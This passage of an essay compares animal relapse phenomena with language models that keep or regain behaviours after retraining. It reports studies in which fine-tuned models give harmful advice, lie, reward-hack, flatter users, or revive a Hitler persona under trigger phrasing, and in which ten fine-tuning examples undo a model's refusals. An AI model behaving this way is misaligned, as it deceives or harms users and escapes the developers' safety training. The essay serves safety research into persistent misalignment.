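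A second experiment supports the claim about the bottom layers. When the researchers froze the bottom seven layers and trained only the rest on the new people, accuracy on the old questions was 44 percent instead of 11. Without old data, none of the standard remedies they tried kept that accuracy above 23 percent while still letting the model learn the new questions almost perfectly. Mixing in 20 percent of the old data gave 77 percent. The bottom layers therefore seem to account for part of the loss, but no single part of the network seems to account for all of it.

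### Relearning a lost fact

If some of the old learning remains, the model should relearn it faster than it would learn something new, an effect called savings that animals also show. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, looked for savings in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Zhou trained the model on a stream of new facts to simulate a system that keeps updating its weights while in use.

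Relearning can be fast for uninteresting reasons. The model may have become familiar with a name, a set of possible answers or a question format without having kept the fact itself. Zhou therefore gave the model invented facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and trained copies with three different histories:

- In one, the model learned the correct fact.
- In another, it saw the same name with an unrelated code, and the same answer attached to a different name, but never the fact.
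- In the third, it learned a false answer to the same question.

Each fact took each role across the copies, so differences in difficulty between facts canceled out. Every copy then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, when forgetting was deepest, Zhou retaught each fact with two sentences and tested it with differently worded questions.

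Over the first 16 updates, the odds of the right answer rose about 19 percent more for facts the model had once learned than for facts it had only been near. The difference was positive in all three training runs. In a later round that included the false answers, the advantage was almost the same size, and practicing the question with a false answer gave no detectable advantage. Relearning a fact took about 0.7 fewer updates than the roughly four needed for a completely new fact, a saving of about 18 percent.

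The forgetting was only partial. Before any reteaching, a model that had learned a fact still had about one and a half times the odds of answering correctly, and this head start was larger than the savings. Zhou adjusted for it in two ways and the savings remained, but both adjustments compare facts that may not be well matched. An attempt to force complete forgetting left the model doing badly at everything. The evidence comes from three runs with one small model and made-up facts.

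The saving stayed about the same between steps 50 and 250, while the model's answers first got worse and then partly recovered on their own. How often a model shows a behavior is therefore a poor guide to how much training would bring it back.

By contrast, the DeltaNet networks that Qiao tested relearned an extinguished response practically no faster than a new one. Those networks kept their associations in a single small table that error correction had emptied, whereas a language model spreads what it learns over billions of weights. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because a much smaller recurrent network also showed savings. In *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), the simulated network lost an association when the cue appeared without its usual outcome, then reacquired it faster than it had first learned it. That experiment is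 closer to extinction than Zhou's, because the missing outcome itself caused the loss.

Repeatedly losing and relearning a skill may also make it more durable. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that trained in a simple maze until it succeeded 80 percent of the time, then trained in an empty room until its success in the maze fell to 10 percent or less, and repeated this cycle. In six of ten runs, the agent took longer to forget the maze each time. In the other four, it forgot and relearned at a fairly steady pace.

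### Recovery before the material comes back

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found a case in which lost learning returned without a reminder. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten updates for each, then repeated the whole sequence four times. No input contained more than one article, so the text did not show their order.

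After training on the first article, the model's error on that article rose as it trained on others, which is ordinary interference. On the second pass, the error rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had regained more than half of what it had lost. When the researchers shuffled the order of the other articles on each pass, the error kept rising until the first article returned.

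This looks like spontaneous recovery, because learning that had faded came back without further training on the original material. But a rat's extinguished response returns with time alone, and recovers more after a longer break. The network recovers through continued training on neighboring articles in a particular order, and its recovery grows as the original article's next appearance approaches. A model whose weights were frozen after the sixtieth article would not recover the first, however long the developer waited.

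Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. After a few passes through the sequence, training on one article also lowered the error on nearby articles, both earlier and later in the sequence. The last layer's weights moved in a spiral, completing one loop per pass, so as an article was about to come up again, they moved back toward where they had been when the model last trained on it. The researchers reproduced the effect in a very small simulation, with one set of numbers that adapts fully to each item and another that changes slowly. The slow set gradually brings neighboring items together until the whole sequence forms a ring. The researchers attribute the effect to neighboring articles coming to share more of the network's weights, not to the network anticipating the next article.

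The effect was much stronger in models with 410 million weights than in those with 160 million, and it also appeared in networks that process images. If a developer repeated training material in a fixed cycle, a habit that one kind of material had weakened could, in principle, start to return before that material came up again. Developers usually shuffle their training data, though, and shuffling removed the effect in these experiments.

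### Renewal in agents that lost a reward

Anselme and Güntürkün describe a simulated animal that showed renewal only if its network could replay old experiences.

In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021), a small simulated robot saw a T-shaped maze through a camera. Reaching the end of either arm earned 1 point, and the left arm earned 10 more. The robot learned to turn left under red light. The researchers then switched to white light and removed the extra points, and the robot's preference for the left arm faded over 300 trials. They then turned the red light back on without restoring the extra points.

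Here the behavior did decline because its reward had stopped. The robot learned by estimating how much reward each action would bring and correcting that estimate by the difference between the received and expected reward, much as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. But in policy-gradient training, a missing reward alone has little effect.

When the red light came back, the robot chose the left arm 59 percent more often than at the end of extinction. A second robot, identical except that it could store only 150 past experiences instead of 5,000, lost the habit faster and showed no renewal, choosing the left arm 14 percent less often than before. The researchers traced the difference to the upper layers of the networks, which in both robots responded to red and white light in nearly the same way at the end of the first stage. Extinction made these responses diverge in the robot with the large memory,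 because its network was still training on old rewarded trials under red light as well as new unrewarded ones under white light, and it had to distinguish the lights to fit both. The small memory held only recent trials, so the new learning overwrote the old.

Renewal was weaker under a light between red and blue than under the original red, and weaker still when the light contained more blue. Khoo and colleagues' rats also showed weaker renewal in a third chamber.

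Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, repeated the experiment with a more detailed maze and varied how different the two lights were. The old habit did not return when extinction happened under the same light as training, even with full replay, but a fairly small difference between the lights was enough for it to return. When the network could replay only its last five trials, the habit did not return however different the lights were.

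In these simulations, retraining hides a behavior rather than overwriting it only if the input has some feature that distinguishes the old situation from the new one and the network keeps training on the old experience while it learns the new. Both conditions can hold when a language model is retrained.

### Safety training that holds only in some settings

The closest match to renewal in language models comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can lead to broader misbehavior. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code without disclosing that it is insecure may begin to give harmful advice, lie or praise dictators in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked in *Conditional misalignment* whether common remedies remove this misbehavior or hide it.

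Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat conversations. They then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each, and had another model judge the answers. After the chat training, the model looked almost perfectly well behaved. When they also told it to put its answer in a code template, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without that instruction.

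In the animal experiments, this would correspond to training in one chamber, extinction in a second and a test in the first. The numbers are tiny, however. The model gave 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs, or 2,400 answers in total, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers, compared with about one without the template. All the clear cases came from two of the eight questions.

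Mixing the two kinds of data from the start left far more misaligned behavior. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions.

| Model | Training data | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | almost 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% chats | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
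| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% chats | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% chats | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The difference between the first row and the others is what we would expect from the maze simulations. A model that trains on both kinds of example at once has to keep both responses and a way to tell when each applies. When a model moves on to training on chats alone, nothing in the training preserves the old response, and most of it disappears. The comparison is only suggestive, since language models and maze robots learn differently.

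In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and others found that much more misalignment remained after sequential training. Their models had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks, known as reward hacking, and had become misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misaligned behavior to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent, with tools and a task to carry out. That figure is the worst case among several tests, but the result is more relevant to deployed systems than the code experiments are, because these models had trained with reward in a realistic pipeline.

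The cue that revives a behavior can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model won't behave that way when the sentence is absent. They used a data set that had trained GPT-4.1 to claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31 percent of replies to questions in a certain format. With the added sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", training suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs. Seven of those models claimed the name in at most 1 percent of replies without the sentence, but nearly every time with it. The persona also appeared at substantial rates when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, an opposite instruction that uses many of the same words. A different added sentence worked better, and only prompts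 very close to it brought the persona back.

Training closer to what Anthropic does in practice reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, the sentence used in training brought out misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it trained on another model's answers. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped in a test on DeepSeek-V3.1. These experiments trained only on examples, without reward, so the researchers leave open how strong the effect is in full reinforcement learning.

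The models' weights were frozen, so they learned nothing between the ordinary prompt and the prompt with the code template. Only the input *x* changed, and the weights θ already contained a response to each kind of input. Renewal is therefore the one form of relapse that needs no learning after release and no saved memory. A rat that starts pressing again in its old chamber stops after a while because the food still does not come, and Walther's robot had stopped favoring the left arm by the end of the final stage. But a released model with frozen weights that misbehaves in a quarter of its answers to a certain kind of prompt will go on doing so until someone retrains it or changes the prompt.

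### Return during later training

Developers often update a released model for reasons unrelated to the behaviors they trained away, such as improving its coding. These updates change the weights and could weaken whatever suppresses an old behavior.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with skills when they trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight different tasks in turn. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded as the model trained on later tasks, without any of the old data. In Zhou's study, recall of the old facts also recovered a little while the model was learning new ones, long before any reteaching.

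Safety behavior can shift just as fast. Zheng and colleagues started with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples designed to undermine its refusals, it refused none. After training on ten more, which paired harmful requests with refusals, it refused about 99 percent. A few updates can therefore reverse the effect of extensive safety training, and a few more can restore the refusals. The result does not show that an ordinary update has the same effect, because the first ten examples were chosen to undermine refusals.

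Research on unlearning, which aims to make a model lose particular knowledge, has produced similar results. Zhou cites several studies in which further training brought back what a model seemed to have lost. In one, by Lee and others, a model that had once had an ability relearned it faster than an identically behaving model learned it for the first time. A developer who trains away flattery therefore has reason to measure it again after every later update, including updates unrelated to style.

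### A calculation about resurgence

Kappel and Cheng came close to testing resurgence. They rewarded the left arm with points under white light, then moved the points to the right arm under blue light. When the white light returned, the agent went back to the left arm at once. But the researchers had also moved the points back to the left arm, so the experiment does not test what happens when neither arm earns points.

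The two-response calculation gives a prediction for language models. Suppose a model flatters in 90 percent of replies, and the developer gives plain replies 1 point and flattering ones 0. If training also includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, flattery stops falling when the two forces balance:

*z* = *z* of the reference + (reward for flattery − reward for plain replies) / β

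If the reference is the original flattering model, with *z* = 2.2, and β = 0.25, then *z* settles at 2.2 − 4 = −1.8, so the model flatters in about 14 percent of replies. If the developer then stops rewarding plain replies, the reward difference becomes zero and *z* moves back toward 2.2. The rate of flattery rises back toward 90 percent, even though flattery has not been rewarded since retraining began.

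This has the form of resurgence, but it depends on which reference model the developer chooses. With no penalty, removing the reward for plain replies would on average leave flattery unchanged. With a reference model that rarely flatters, flattery would fall further. The GPT-4o update is only partly similar. OpenAI believed it had weakened a signal that limited flattery, but the update also sometimes rewarded agreeable replies directly.

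### Relapse or poor generalization

A skeptic could say that much of this is not relapse. If a model misbehaved in agent tasks both before and after its safety training, the behavior never stopped there, so it did not return. The safety training failed to generalize, meaning that what the model learned in one kind of situation did not carry over to another.

The models trained on mixed data learned from the start to respond one way to prompts that looked like code and another way to the rest. They never misbehaved everywhere and then stopped, so their misbehavior is not a relapse. Similarly, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on will learn to press only then. Psychologists call this discrimination, and they would not say that the rat relapses each time the light comes on.

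The objection is weaker for models that learned a misbehavior first and had safety training afterward. Renewal in animals is itself a failure to generalize. The rats in Khoo and colleagues' experiment had no extinction sessions in the chamber where they had learned to expect the drink, so the response had never faded there. Renewal is interesting because the original learning spreads more widely than the extinction does. Walther's robot carried its preference for the left arm from red light to white, but did not carry the later learning back to red. Anthropic's models likewise misbehaved well beyond the tasks in which they had learned to cheat, while the safety training worked best on prompts like those it used.

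How well the retraining generalized still varies widely. In Dubiński and colleagues' sequential experiment, the chats seem to have removed most of the misbehavior, even under the code template. The remaining rate was 0.41 percent, compared with 25 percent in the model trained on 90 percent insecure code, though the two models differ in more than the order of their training. In Anthropic's worst case, only about 30 percent of the misbehavior disappeared.

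The objection does not apply to the experiments by Zheng and Zhou, which tested models on the same kind of question before the loss, after it and after reteaching. The old answers disappeared and then came back, or came back faster. But the models had lost facts through interference, and recovering them mostly required deliberate practice.

A developer could distinguish the two readings for flattery by measuring it throughout in two settings, such as chats and code reviews. Suppose the model flatters in 30 percent of replies in both, and the developer retrains it on chats until the rate there is 2 percent. If the rate in code reviews is still 30 percent, the retraining did not reduce flattery there. If the rate is 2 percent in both settings and an unrelated update later raises it to 15 percent, the flattery has returned.

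The remedy is much the same in either case. Extinction in several settings reduces relapse in animals and in exposure therapy, and safety training on agent tasks as well as chats should leave fewer settings where the old behavior survives. It is harder to know which settings to include. A developer who knows that a model was once trained on insecure code can test it with code templates, but would otherwise have little reason to try them. The persona's return under an instruction forbidding it suggests that guessing will miss some triggers.
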